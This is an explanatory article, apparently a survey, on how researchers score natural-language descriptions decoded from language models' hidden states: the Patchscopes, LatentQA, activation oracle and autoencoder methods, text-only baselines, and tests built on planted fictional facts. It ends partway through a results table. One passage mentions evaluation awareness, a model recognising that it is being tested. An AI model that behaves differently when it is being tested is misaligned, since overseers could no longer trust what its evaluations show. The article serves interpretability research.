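# Scoring the accuracy of natural-language descriptions decoded from hidden states

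## What a decoded description is, and why it has no answer key

A large language model turns text into vectors, which are long lists of numbers, transforms them many times, and finally converts the result into a prediction of the next word. Since 2024, researchers have developed several methods for translating the intermediate vectors into ordinary language, so a person can read "a road trip in Texas" instead of several thousand numbers. They hope the descriptions will reveal information, assumptions or plans that are encoded in the vectors but don't appear in the model's output. The descriptions are useful only if they are accurate, and their accuracy is hard to measure because there is usually nothing to check them against.

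### Hidden states

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Take the input "She drove two hours from Dallas to Paris", and suppose for simplicity that each of its eight words is one token. The model looks up a starting vector for each token, called its embedding, and passes the eight vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer does two things. An attention step adds to the vector at each position some material from that position and the ones before it, and a small neural network (an MLP) then processes each position separately and adds its result. If $h_i^{\ell}$ is the vector at token $i$ after layer $\ell$, then, leaving out some rescaling,

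$$\hat h_i^{\ell} = h_i^{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attention}^{\ell}(h_1^{\ell-1},\dots,h_i^{\ell-1}), \qquad h_i^{\ell} = \hat h_i^{\ell} + \mathrm{MLP}^{\ell}(\hat h_i^{\ell}).$$

Each $h_i^{\ell}$ is a hidden state, or activation. A model with 32 layers produces 8 × 32 = 256 of them for this sentence, and $h_8^{16}$ is the one at "Paris" in layer 16, halfway through the model.

Position and layer both limit what a state can contain. The state at "two" cannot reflect the word "Dallas", which comes later. The state at "Paris" can reflect the whole sentence, since sixteen rounds of attention can have brought in information from the seven earlier words. In the lowest layers, the state at "Paris" will probably hold little beyond the word itself.

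The sentence also leaves open which Paris is meant. A reader who knows the geography will think of the small city of Paris in Texas, about two hours by road from Dallas, although the text never mentions Texas. A model may represent "Paris" as that city by layer 16 or only in a later layer, or it may represent it as the French capital in every layer.

### Turning a state into text

The basic operation is patching, which means copying a vector from one run of a model into another run. It involves a target model, whose state someone wants to read, and a verbalizer, which receives the state and writes the description. The verbalizer is often a copy of the target model. Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, set the procedure out in general form:

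1. Run the target model on the input and save the state $h_i^{\ell}$, here the one at "Paris".
2. Write a second prompt that contains a placeholder, for example "Tell me facts about x".
3. Run the verbalizer on the second prompt up to some layer $\ell^*$, and overwrite its state at the placeholder's position $i^*$ with the saved one: $\bar h_{i^*}^{\ell^*} \leftarrow f(h_i^{\ell})$.
4. Let the verbalizer finish its computation and generate text, one token at a time.

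The function $f$ leaves the vector unchanged when the verbalizer is a copy of the target model. When the two models differ, $f$ is usually a learned mapping from one model's vectors to the other's.

The original sentence appears nowhere in the second prompt, so if the verbalizer writes "Paris is a city in north-east Texas", the name of the city presumably came through the patched vector. The rest may have come from the verbalizer itself, which is a language model with its own knowledge of the world and still has layers of computation to run after the patch. Ghandeharioun and colleagues therefore claim only that the method reveals what the computation after the patch can decode from the state.

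A description that omits Texas is no easier to interpret, because the vector may still have contained Texas. An ordinary language model has never processed a foreign vector in the middle of a prompt. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that inserting one can push the verbalizer into conditions unlike its training, where it distorts or loses part of the content.

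Five methods build on this operation.

Patchscopes needs no training, and its user adapts the second prompt to the question. The prompt "The largest city in x" elicits one attribute of a country, while a few examples of names followed by descriptions lead the verbalizer to describe whatever the patched state stands for. Ghandeharioun and colleagues use a prompt with such examples and the input "Diana, Princess of Wales" to illustrate how the description of the last token changes from layer to layer, from a country in the United Kingdom to a royal title to Diana herself.

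*SelfIE* (Chen, Vondrick and Mao, 2024) appeared at about the same time and also needs no training. It uses a chat model's ability to repeat or summarise a message on request. It puts a placeholder where the message would be, follows it with a request such as "Please repeat the previous message", and patches the hidden state into the placeholder, so that the verbalizer processes the vector as if it were a passage of text.

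*LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024) introduced the task of the same name, answering open-ended questions about hidden states, and a training method for it, Latent Interpretation Tuning. This method fine-tunes the verbalizer on hidden states paired with questions and answers. It inserts the states of all the input's tokens at one layer together, whereas Patchscopes and SelfIE typically insert the state of a single token.

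Activation oracles extend that training to a wider mixture of tasks. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) give the verbalizer a prompt with a layer number, one placeholder for each state, and a question. The training questions ask about the standing instructions given to a chat model, yes-or-no properties of a text such as its sentiment, and the words just before or after the tokens the states came from. Karvonen and colleagues scale the incoming vector $v$ to the length of the verbalizer's own state $h$ at the placeholder, then add it to $h$ instead of overwriting $h$: $h' = h + \lVert h\rVert \, v/\lVert v\rVert$.

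A natural language autoencoder (NLA) uses one fixed prompt instead of questions. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) use a prompt that asks for four or five snippets of text describing a vector, and they replace one token's embedding with the rescaled hidden state. They train the verbalizer, which writes the description, together with a second model, the reconstructor, which must rebuild the hidden state from that description.

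The form of the output affects what can be scored. An oracle's answer to "Which country is this city in?" is right or wrong on one point. An NLA's snippets contain many separate claims, each of which may be true or false, and they also leave things out. But a question gives the verbalizer a hint. Asked whether the city is in Texas, an oracle can guess "yes" from the wording, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give more weight to a fact that appears in a description unprompted.

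### Why nobody can look up the right answer

In much of machine learning, people supply the answer key. For example, someone looks at a photograph and writes "a dog on a beach", and a captioning program is scored on how well its caption matches. But nobody can inspect the several thousand numbers in a hidden state and write down what they mean, so nobody has assembled a general collection of states with their correct descriptions. In the conference abstract of *LatentQA*, Pan and colleagues name this as a key difficulty, and they call the dataset they built instead "pseudo-labeled".

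They get around the problem by giving the target model an instruction, such as to evoke a sense of triumphant hubris in its next reply, and saving the resulting states. A separate language model writes a question and answer to match the instruction. The label therefore describes the instruction. Treating it as a description of the state assumes that the target model took in the instruction and that the states at the chosen tokens encode it. That assumption is reasonable for a short, direct instruction.

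The training of NLAs starts from a similar guess. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5, a language model made by their employer Anthropic, read snippets of text and list what another language model would be "thinking about" where each snippet stops. Claude saw only the text, not the hidden states. Later training doesn't need these labels, but the researchers acknowledge that they lack ground truth for the content of hidden states in general and can only identify particular settings where they expect certain content.

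Anyone who still tried to write the key for $h_8^{16}$ by hand would find at least three readings of the question "what is in this state?": what the input text contained, what the vector carries, and what the model uses. The input contained the words "two hours". The vector at "Paris" may or may not carry them, since attention copies only some information forward. Even if it does, the later layers may never use them. Methods that decode a state address what it carries. Barez and colleagues stress that successful decoding does not show that the model uses the decoded information. To test whether it does, a researcher has to intervene by altering the state, letting the model run on, and seeing whether its output changes.

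What a hidden state "carries" depends on how much computation is allowed in extracting it. The most restricted method in common use is the linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts one property from a hidden state. It multiplies each number in the state by a learned weight, adds up the results, and compares the sum with a threshold. A researcher might train one on many states to separate texts about Texas from texts about France. Because a probe does so little computation, its success suggests that the target model had already represented the property in an accessible form.

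A sparse autoencoder, another restricted reader, learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and approximates each hidden state as a weighted sum of a few of them. Training doesn't specify what the features should mean, so a person or a language model has to work out afterwards what each one stands for, such as American place names, usually from the texts on which it is most active.

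A verbalizer is far less restricted. In a post on activation oracles, Anthropic gives the example of a model that represents various facts about a user but has never combined them to conclude that the user is Irish. An oracle trained to guess demographics might combine them itself and answer "Irish". In the running example, a capable verbalizer can conclude "Texas" from a vector that preserves "Dallas", "Paris" and "two hours", whether or not the target model did. If the whole input can be recovered from a state, so can anything that can be worked out from the input.

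Restricted readers do not provide an answer key either, because they can miss information. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that probes and sparse autoencoders may overlook information that a model stores in a nonlinear form. A stronger reader can add information that is not there. Researchers must therefore choose how strong a reader to use, and each choice would give a different answer key.

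Many descriptions of one state can also be true at once. At "Paris" the vector might carry the information that the word is a place name, the text is in English, the subject is female, someone is travelling by car, the clause could end here, and a full stop is likely to follow. A description that mentions two of these is correct but incomplete, and nobody can measure how incomplete without a full list of what the state carries. Claims also differ in how specific they are. "The text is about travel" is a safer claim than "the text mentions a two-hour drive", so a verbalizer could raise its share of true claims by staying vague. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the possibility, which they call speculative, that some of the content has no ready expression in words. If so, even the best English description would leave out part of the state.

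It is not even obvious which words of a description have anything to do with the state. A language model that has begun a sentence will continue it fluently. Chen and colleagues give the case of a state that their verbalizer renders as "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction". The state may contain that whole thought, or it may contain only the mountain's name, with the verbalizer supplying the rest as a likely continuation. To separate the two, they compute a relevancy score for each word $t_i$ of the description:

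$$P(t_i \mid I, t_{<i}, h) - P(t_i \mid I, t_{<i}),$$

where $I$ is the interpretation prompt (the second prompt in the procedure above), $t_{<i}$ stands for the words already written, and $h$ is the patched state. A word scores high if patching in the state made it much more probable. That is worth knowing, but it measures dependence and not truth. The word "France" might depend strongly on the vector at "Paris" merely because the name prompts it, even if the target model had settled on Texas. And a true word can score near zero when the words before it already made it almost certain.

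Some descriptions make claims about what a model believes or suspects, which researchers cannot observe directly and can only infer. One could ask a person who wrote the sentence about Dallas which Paris they meant. One can ask a language model too, but its reply comes from a further computation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues make this point about evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. A follow-up question lets the model draw inferences from the whole conversation that it may not have drawn at the time, and the answer is only useful if the model reports honestly. The answer "Texas" would not show that $h_8^{16}$ already encoded Texas. What the model writes next is also some evidence. A continuation in which she parks near the Eiffel Tower would suggest Paris, France, while one in which she looks for a hotel would fit either city.

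### True of the input, uninformative about the model

Suppose that a verbalizer describes $h_8^{16}$ as "a drive from Dallas to Paris, Texas". Anyone who checks this against the sentence will mark it correct, but the verbalizer could have produced it in different ways. The target model may have represented the destination as the Texan city, and the verbalizer may have read that off the vector. Or the verbalizer may have recovered only the two place names and added "Texas" from its own training. It could have done this whether the target model represented the destination as the French capital or as neither city in particular. The description is the same in every case, so we can't tell which one occurred by checking that it is true of the trip.

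Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, treat this as the central problem for the whole family of methods. In their example, a verbalizer is asked which country a person called Alice comes from. It may read the country from the target model's hidden state, or it may recover only the input text (text inversion) and answer from its own knowledge of Alice. Only the first route conveys what they call privileged information, which is information about the target model that its hidden states reveal and its input text does not. A simple control is to give a language model the same question and the input text, without the hidden state, and measure its accuracy. If this text-only baseline matches the verbalizer, the test did not require knowledge of the target model's internals.

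The description still has some value in the less favourable cases. The verbalizer never saw the sentence, so the appearance of "Dallas" is some evidence that the vector at "Paris" still carries information from an earlier word at layer 16. But someone reading the target model's hidden states presumably wanted to know how the model understood the word "Paris", and the description doesn't show that.

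A description can also be wrong about the input but right about the hidden state. Suppose the target model has mistaken the trip's destination for the French capital, and the verbalizer reports "a journey to the capital of France". That description is accurate about the state though false about the trip, and people build these tools to make this kind of discovery. A grader who compares descriptions with the input would count it as an error.

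### What researchers use instead

Researchers who score descriptions therefore choose something that they can observe and that ought to go along with the truth. Several of these substitutes need someone to decide whether a claim agrees with a text or a reference answer, and in practice that is often an LLM judge, a language model that grades descriptions under a written rubric. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, for example, had Claude Haiku 4.5 split NLA descriptions into separate claims and compare each with the input text, and they warn that it sometimes misjudges. A judge of this sort can confirm that the text mentions Dallas. It has no means of confirming that the model was expecting a sentence about Texas. The main stand-ins are these:

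| Stand-in for the truth | A description scores well if |
|---|---|
| Known facts about entities | it gives the fact that a reference list records for the person or thing in the input |
| Planted facts | it names a secret or a habit that researchers trained into the target model |
| Linear probes | it agrees with classifiers trained on the target model's states |
| LLM judge | a language model marks its claims as correct under a written rubric |
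| Simulation | someone who has only the description can predict or produce the inputs that activate what it describes |
| Reconstruction | another model can rebuild the hidden state from it |
| Predicted changes | it shifts as expected when researchers change something that should alter the model's belief |

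## Scoring against known facts about entities and authors

The simplest of these stand-ins is a list of recorded facts. If a text mentions the United States, for example, a description decoded from the text's hidden states can be checked for the word "dollar", the country's currency. Ghandeharioun and colleagues tested Patchscopes this way, and Pan and colleagues later tested their LatentQA verbalizer on some of the same kinds of fact. The test is easy to run and looks objective. But a language model that has only the text can also name the dollar, so a good score may provide no information about the target model's internals.

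### One triple, step by step

The facts come from a dataset by Hernandez and colleagues, which stores each one as a triple of subject, relation and object. One such triple is (United States, currency, dollar). The dataset covers 25 factual relations, such as a company's chief executive or a country's largest city, and 8 commonsense ones, such as the colour of a fruit's skin. It also has templates that put each relation into words. Scoring Patchscopes on the currency triple goes like this:

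1. Take a piece of text that mentions the subject, for example "released in the United States on May 2, 2003." Ghandeharioun and colleagues sampled five passages from Wikipedia articles for each triple and cut each to a window of at most 20 tokens.
2. Run the target model on the text and save the hidden state at "States", the last token of the subject, from one layer.
3. Run the verbalizer on a prompt such as "The official currency of x", with the saved state patched in at "x".
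4. Let the verbalizer generate up to 20 tokens and search them for "dollar". If the word appears anywhere, the output counts as correct.

The 20-token limit leaves room for a fluent answer, which may not begin with the object. Nothing in the text from step 1 concerns money, so a model has to supply the word "dollar" from its own knowledge. As with "Texas" in the example of the drive from Dallas, a correct answer does not show whether the target model supplied the word before the patch or the verbalizer supplied it afterwards.

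Ghandeharioun and colleagues used GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, as the target model and kept only the triples it could already complete from a written prompt. This filter is reasonable, because if GPT-J hasn't learned a country's currency, a failure to decode it isn't evidence about Patchscopes. But the filter also means that a text-only baseline would get every remaining triple right by construction, so no score on this test could show that the hidden state revealed more than the prompt would have. After a further cut of relations with too few examples, 12 relations and 1,453 examples remained. Patchscopes named the right currency 51% of the time. Its scores on the other relations ranged from 18% for the constellation a star belongs to, to 92% for the phase of a substance, which has very few possible answers.

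Searching for a string is a crude way to grade a sentence, and sample outputs from Li and colleagues show how it can accept bad answers. For a text about game controllers, where the correct answer was "Sony", Patchscopes continued the prompt "The company which developed" with "4 Pro is a Sony exclusive". This passes even though it doesn't name a developer. For a text about New Zealand, one output mentioned the peso and then the US dollar. It would pass if the reference answer were simply "dollar", as it is in the United States triple, even though the US dollar isn't New Zealand's currency. In a separate test with invented facts, Li and colleagues traced a stray success to the answer's letters appearing inside a longer word. The rule can also reject a reasonable answer. For a text about paella and the Balearic Islands, the LatentQA verbalizer gave the dish's country of origin as the Balearic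 Islands, which belong to Spain, but the only accepted answer was "Spain".

A verbalizer's score on this test also depends on how the question is worded. Li and colleagues used LatentQA to decode the same hidden states, taken from a text about the New Zealand fifty-cent coin, with two different prompts. It answered with the fifty-cent coin when asked for "the official currency" and with the New Zealand dollar when asked for "the monetary unit". Across four harmless rewordings of each prompt, average accuracy fell by 0.044 for LatentQA and 0.014 for Patchscopes, and on one relation a single rewording cut accuracy by as much as 60%. Prompts that suggested a wrong answer lowered accuracy more, especially for LatentQA.

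### Thirty-two chances per question

Step 3 does not specify which layer of the verbalizer to insert the state into. Ghandeharioun and colleagues tried every layer and counted Patchscopes as correct if any output contained the object. They repeated this for each layer of the target model that could supply a state, and averaged the results. When Li and colleagues applied the same rule to Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, each state produced 32 outputs, only one of which had to contain the object.

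The rule suits Ghandeharioun and colleagues' question of whether an attribute can be decoded from a state at all. Some insertion layers work badly for reasons unrelated to the state's content. If the state is inserted at a late layer, the verbalizer has already processed the placeholder "x" in its earlier layers, and the tokens it generates can still draw on that processing. In a related experiment, patching a state for "Paris Hilton" into layer 7 produced the description "Placeholder for a variable or concept", which is weak evidence that the state lacks information about the entity.

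As a measure of accuracy, though, the rule is very generous. Suppose a verbalizer ignores the hidden state and guesses, and each output has a probability $p$ of containing the right word. If the $n$ outputs are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$P = 1 - (1-p)^n.$$

With $p = 0.05$ and $n = 32$ this gives $1 - 0.95^{32} \approx 0.81$, so a guesser whose outputs are each right one time in twenty would get 81% of the questions right. The true inflation is probably smaller, because neighbouring layers often give similar text and the outputs are therefore not independent. On the relation between athletes and their sports, Patchscopes scored 0.73 with Llama. A guesser with independent outputs would reach that score if each had a 4% chance of being right, which is not hard when there are only a few popular professional sports.

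Li and colleagues checked this by giving a text-only model the same number of chances. They used questions about invented people with randomly assigned attributes, so that a name gave no clue to the answer. Patchscopes found the right favourite board game for 27% of the people and the right sport for 24%. A Llama model that received no hidden states, prompted 32 times with different random seeds, found each for 19%. Repeated guessing would therefore produce most of Patchscopes' apparent success on these two attributes. The text-only model's replies also tended to run past the 20-token limit, which may account for some of the remaining gap. On favourite foods and drinks, where a lucky guess is much less likely, both methods scored 1% or less.

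Removing the extra chances also lowers the scores on ordinary facts. With all 32 outputs, Patchscopes averaged 0.38 over six relations on Llama. When Li and colleagues took the state from layer 15 only and patched it into a single layer, no relation scored above 0.16. The comparison is imperfect because they may have chosen a poor layer, but someone using Patchscopes on an unfamiliar state would also have to choose among 32 outputs, many of them contradicting each other, without knowing the correct answer.

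The rule may also make scores unstable. When Li and colleagues reran the Llama experiment with the same method but processed the inputs one after another instead of in parallel on separate processors, the average rose from 0.38 to 0.49. They attribute the change to non-determinism in the computation. Under the formula above, the success rate per output only has to rise from about 1.5% to 2.1% to produce that increase, so small numerical differences that change a few outputs could be enough. A difference of ten points between two Patchscopes scores should not carry much weight unless someone has repeated the runs.

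### The text-only baseline

Even a verbalizer with one output per question may not need the hidden state to answer. Li and colleagues measured this directly using two models of similar size, Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 8B. In the main experiment, each model served as both target and verbalizer. The LatentQA verbalizer received the states of all the tokens and gave one answer, while Patchscopes received the state of one token and had an output for every layer. For the text-only baseline, the same model received the input text followed by the relation prompt, with no hidden state and no extra training. In the running example, the input would be "released in the United States on May 2, 2003." followed by the request for the official currency.

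On Llama, the LatentQA verbalizer and the text-only baseline both averaged 0.64 over the six relations, and Patchscopes averaged 0.38. On Ministral, LatentQA averaged 0.61, the baseline 0.68 and Patchscopes 0.27. On average, neither method that reads hidden states outperformed the baseline, which reads only the text.

The averages hide some differences between relations. On Llama, the LatentQA verbalizer was significantly better than the baseline at naming an athlete's position (0.66 against 0.59) and sport (0.84 against 0.76), but significantly worse at naming the country a food comes from (0.45 against 0.58). If any of these results reflect privileged information, the athlete results are the most likely to. But on Ministral, the verbalizer's lead on positions shrank to 0.59 against 0.57, and the baseline was ahead on sports, 0.83 to 0.78. The grading rule also favours the trained verbalizer,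 which has learned to answer briefly, over a chat model that may use up its 20 tokens on a preamble.

Li and colleagues show that these questions can't distinguish a verbalizer that reads the target model's knowledge from one that doesn't. The target model, the verbalizer (a copy of the target model) and the text-only model can all answer that Americans use dollars, so we can't tell from the answer which model's knowledge produced it. A high score on these questions is therefore no evidence of privileged information, but the result doesn't show that the verbalizers had no access to the target model's knowledge.

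Low scores are a little more informative. If a verbalizer fails on a question that the text-only model answers easily, either the target model has dropped the relevant part of the input by the layer being decoded or the verbalizer cannot read it. Li and colleagues therefore accept the test only as a check on whether information from the input survives in the hidden states.

Li and colleagues tried to separate the two sources of knowledge by using a verbalizer from a different family, with Llama as the target and Ministral as the verbalizer. LatentQA accuracy on currencies fell from 0.79 to 0.00, and it was 0.20 or lower on every other relation. The outputs were fluent but unrelated to the facts. Paella, for instance, became a Japanese dish. They acknowledge that better training might fix this. For now, the verbalizers that score well on known facts are closely related to their targets and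 share most of their knowledge.

### Text inversion

The baseline shows that the text is enough to answer the questions, but a verbalizer is never given the text. Text inversion can explain the verbalizer's success only if the hidden states contain enough of the text to answer from. To test whether they do, Li and colleagues first trained an inverter, a model that reconstructs a passage from its hidden states at layer 15 of Llama. They trained it on 8.8 million web passages, which did not include the test questions. They then used the inverter to reconstruct the test inputs from their hidden states. Finally, an ordinary Llama model with no access to those hidden states answered the relation prompts from the reconstructed text.

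The inverter recovered the text almost word for word from the states of all the tokens, scoring 95 on BLEU, a measure of overlapping word sequences that runs from 0 to 100. The better of two inverters scored only 13 from the state of a single token. It usually preserved the structure of the sentence but lost some of the details. For example, it changed the date in "Released in the United States on May 2, 2003" to September 23, which doesn't affect the answer to a question about currency. But in another text it changed the names Percy Snow and Eric Snow to Michael Swan and Joe Swan, which makes it impossible to tell from the reconstruction which sport the original men played.

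The table below shows accuracy on Llama for each relation. The recovered-text columns use states from layer 15, while the figures for the two verbalizers are averages over the first 15 layers.

| Relation | LatentQA | Original text | Text recovered from all states | Patchscopes (any of 32 outputs) | Text recovered from one state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country's currency | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
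| Food's country of origin | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Athlete's position | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| Athlete's sport | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| Product's maker | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| Star's constellation | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.05 |
| Average | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.31 |

When all the states are available, answering from recovered text works as well on average as the LatentQA verbalizer. This is expected when the text is recovered nearly intact, because answering from it then reproduces the text-only baseline. Text recovered from a single state beats Patchscopes on currencies, foods and products, with one answer against Patchscopes' 32. It does much worse on athletes and stars, probably because those questions depend on an exact name and the inverter tends to lose names.

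The experiment shows that inversion is possible. At layer 15, the hidden states still contain most of what a reader would need to answer these questions from the input, so a verbalizer could succeed by recovering some or all of the text and drawing on its own knowledge. The experiment does not show that any verbalizer works this way. The inverter was trained on millions of examples, and a LatentQA verbalizer, trained on different data for a different purpose, may reach similar scores in another way. Successful inversion also doesn't rule out further content in the hidden states. A state from which "the United States" can be recovered might also encode "dollar", which the inverter isn't trained to report.

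The design could also leak information, as Li and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. A reconstruction could contain extra words that reflect the target model's internal processing, which would give privileged information to the model that answers from it. They think this is unlikely because the inverter's training rewards exact copying. Their argument is convincing for reconstructions from all the states, which are nearly exact. It is less convincing for reconstructions from a single state, where the inverter turned "Pizza Hut Park" into "the Emirates Stadium". The replacement is a plausible football ground, and it is hard to tell whether the inverter invented it or based it on information in the state.

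Telling the two explanations apart requires questions on which the text and the target model's knowledge lead to different answers. Li and colleagues suggest looking for inputs that the target and the verbalizer would respond to differently, or facts that only one of them is recent enough to know. They also built PersonaQA, a dataset of facts about people who don't exist, and trained a target model on it.

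### What the model cannot report about an author

Another solution is to keep real texts and real facts but choose questions that the target model answers badly from the text. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) do this for NLAs, which were introduced in an earlier paper that Mossing co-wrote. They look for latent knowledge, which a model has but can't or won't state when asked. The candidates they consider are facts about a text's author. A writer's age affects their vocabulary, spelling and choice of subjects, so a model that has learned to predict the next word has probably learned to detect it. But chat assistants are seldom trained to guess a writer's age, so they may be poor at stating what they have detected.

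The target model is Qwen3-8B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and the labels come from collections of documents whose authors or dates are on record:

| Attribute | Documents | Possible answers | Positions read per document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author's age | 901 blog posts | 10–19, 20–29, 30 and over | 8 |
| Historical period | 996 excerpts from books | 1700–1780, 1780–1860, 1860–1920 | 4 |
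| Native language | 849 essays in English | nine languages, English among them | 5 |

Bazzani and Mossing first removed documents that state or directly imply the answer, such as a post in which the writer gives their age. They then ran Qwen3-8B on each remaining document, picked token positions at random, and had the NLA describe the hidden state at each position eight times. Finally, they asked Qwen3-8B for the attribute, once given the document and once given only the descriptions. They repeated the comparison with 32 wordings of the question, so that a poor score on the text could not be due to one badly worded prompt. With almost every wording, Qwen3-8B was more accurate from the descriptions than from the document.

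The two main objections to the triples don't apply to this result. Qwen3-8B reads all the descriptions of a document together and gives one answer, so it gets no credit for a correct word among wrong ones. The text-only baseline, which on average matched or beat the verbalizers on the triples, also does worse than the descriptions here. If the NLA only recovered the text, its descriptions would be unlikely to help Qwen3-8B more than the text itself. An NLA could simply copy its input, since repeating it word for word is one way to help the reconstructor. Bazzani and Mossing call this a degenerate solution, but the descriptions from their standard NLA shared runs of only 2.8 consecutive tokens with the document on average.

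A less simple form of text inversion remains possible, however. The NLA's verbalizer started as a copy of Qwen3-8B and then received further training. In the first phase, Claude Sonnet 4.6 read passages of web text and wrote down the two or three features most useful for predicting what came next, and the verbalizer learned to produce descriptions of that kind. It might therefore recover the gist of a passage from the hidden state and then infer for itself that the prose is Victorian. Qwen3-8B without this training might fail to draw the same conclusion from the full text only because it had not learned to comment on texts in this way. A control would settle the matter if it used another copy of Qwen3-8B, trained to write the same descriptions from the text instead of the hidden states. Li and colleagues built a similar control for LatentQA by training a Llama model on the LatentQA questions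 with the text in place of the states. The comparison by Bazzani and Mossing has no such control.

They report a different kind of limit. Given only the text, Claude Opus 4.8, a much more capable model, identified the attributes far more accurately than Qwen3-8B did. The information was therefore in the documents and is latent only relative to Qwen3-8B. It is not privileged in Li and colleagues' sense, because a more capable model can get it without access to hidden states.

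The NLA descriptions might be evidence of what Qwen3-8B represents about the blogger, whereas Opus's reading of the post is not. But the descriptions are still scored against facts about the blogger, so one that accurately reports Qwen3-8B's incorrect estimate of the blogger's age will lose marks.

A low score can also have more than one explanation. Further training and changes to the NLA's design raised many of Bazzani and Mossing's other scores but did little for author age. Age is also much harder for Opus to infer from the text than period or native language. They take this as a sign that the hidden states may contain little information about age, in which case a better verbalizer would not help. Scores for historical period, by contrast, improved when they gave the NLA a summary of the states at earlier positions as well as the current state. At least some of the model's information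 about period is evidently easier to decode from several positions than from one.

They compare versions of the NLA using a stricter procedure than asking Qwen3-8B. Opus reads the descriptions of a document and lists each distinct claim about the attribute once. If the claims conflict, credit is split between the answers they indicate. A verbalizer therefore can't get full credit by mentioning every age group somewhere in its eight positions, which it could do under the rule used for Patchscopes. The final score also weights each possible answer equally, regardless of how many documents it applies to, so always naming the most common age group gives no advantage.

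The test depends on what the target model can't report, so it won't necessarily work for other models. Bazzani and Mossing expect it to work for models about as capable as Qwen3-8B, but their figures show that it would fail for Opus 4.8, which can simply state the answers. For a stronger target, they recommend looking for new attributes that would help the model predict the next word but that it can't reliably report. They recommend confirming the choice by giving the model the text and asking for those attributes directly.

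## Scoring against facts planted in the model

A verbalizer can answer questions about currencies or athletes from what it learned in training. To rule this out, researchers can invent a fact and train the target model on it, which gives them a known answer that was not in the verbalizer's training data. If a description includes the fact when the test prompt doesn't mention it, the fact presumably came through the hidden state. The results so far conflict. When Li and colleagues planted facts about imaginary people, LatentQA and Patchscopes recovered almost nothing that guessing could not explain. The activation oracles of Karvonen and colleagues recovered some facts of the same kind and some secret words.

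### PersonaQA in three versions

Li and colleagues' dataset, PersonaQA, describes 72 fictional people. Each has a country of origin and a favourite food, drink, music genre, sport and board game. Language models wrote 250 biographies and 250 interviews for each person, and Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on these roughly 36,000 texts. They then ran the fine-tuned model on "My name is" followed by one of the names and saved the hidden states. A verbalizer that had not seen the biographies used these states to complete "The country of origin for x" and five similar prompts.

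The dataset has three versions. In the stereotyped version, the attributes suit the names, so Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan and likes biryani and cricket. The shuffled version reassigns the same attributes at random, so Mohammad Aziz comes from France and likes skiing. The invented version uses made-up names and words, so Gravos Brixuna comes from Veloria and likes a sport called zephyrball.

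The table shows accuracy on Llama, with the text-only baseline for the stereotyped version.

| Attribute | Text-only baseline, stereotyped | LatentQA, stereotyped | LatentQA, shuffled | LatentQA, invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Food | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Drink | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Music genre | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Sport | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
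| Board game | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

On the stereotyped version, the LatentQA verbalizer names the country twice as often as the text-only baseline does. Li and colleagues think this difference is more likely to come from the 20-token limit, which again favours the verbalizer's short answers, than from privileged information.

Shuffling changes only which attributes go with which name. The target model still trains on as many texts and facts, so a verbalizer that read the planted facts should score about as well as before. The verbalizer's score on country fell from 0.72 to 0.03. Nearly all of its original success must therefore have depended on the name, which is present in the hidden states and from which a well-trained language model can guess a country. Li and colleagues also graded the verbalizer's answers about the shuffled model against both sets of attributes, and the answers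 matched the original set better. For example, the verbalizer was more likely to place Mohammad Aziz in Pakistan than in France, although the target model had learned that he was French.

The score drops further, from 0.03 to 0.00, because invented facts rule out lucky guesses. Some foods and sports are popular everywhere, so a verbalizer that always answers "football" will sometimes be right about a shuffled person, but never about someone who plays zephyrball. Invented facts also make the task harder, because the verbalizer has to produce a word it was never trained on. It might detect that a state encodes some particular country and still be unable to produce the name "Veloria". A score of zero doesn't distinguish this failure from a failure to read anything from the state.

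The states also may not have contained the facts. Li and colleagues checked that the model trained on the invented version could mostly complete prompts of the form "x is from", so its weights held the information. But the test states came from "My name is Gravos Brixuna", which can be continued without naming a country. If the model retrieves the country only when the text requires it, the states would lack it and no verbalizer could decode it from them. The scores are also averages over layers 1 to 15 of 32, and the lowest of those layers may contain little more than the name.

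### When the verbalizer knows the invented world

Two follow-up experiments varied the information available to the verbalizer. Li and colleagues extended the invented version to 200 people, with at most ten possible values for each attribute, and fine-tuned the verbalizer on biographies from this world before its LatentQA training. They also trained a logistic probe, a linear probe that assigns a probability to each possible value, on the target model's states. They used 160 people for training and scored all the methods on the 40 held out.

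In one experiment, both the verbalizer and the target model had learned about the invented world of Veloria. In the other, only the verbalizer had, and the target was an ordinary Llama model. A verbalizer that reported only the target model's knowledge should have scored zero in this second experiment.

| Attribute | Logistic probe | LatentQA, both models trained | LatentQA, only verbalizer trained | Patchscopes, both models trained | Patchscopes, only verbalizer trained |
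|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| Food | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| Drink | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Music genre | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Sport | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
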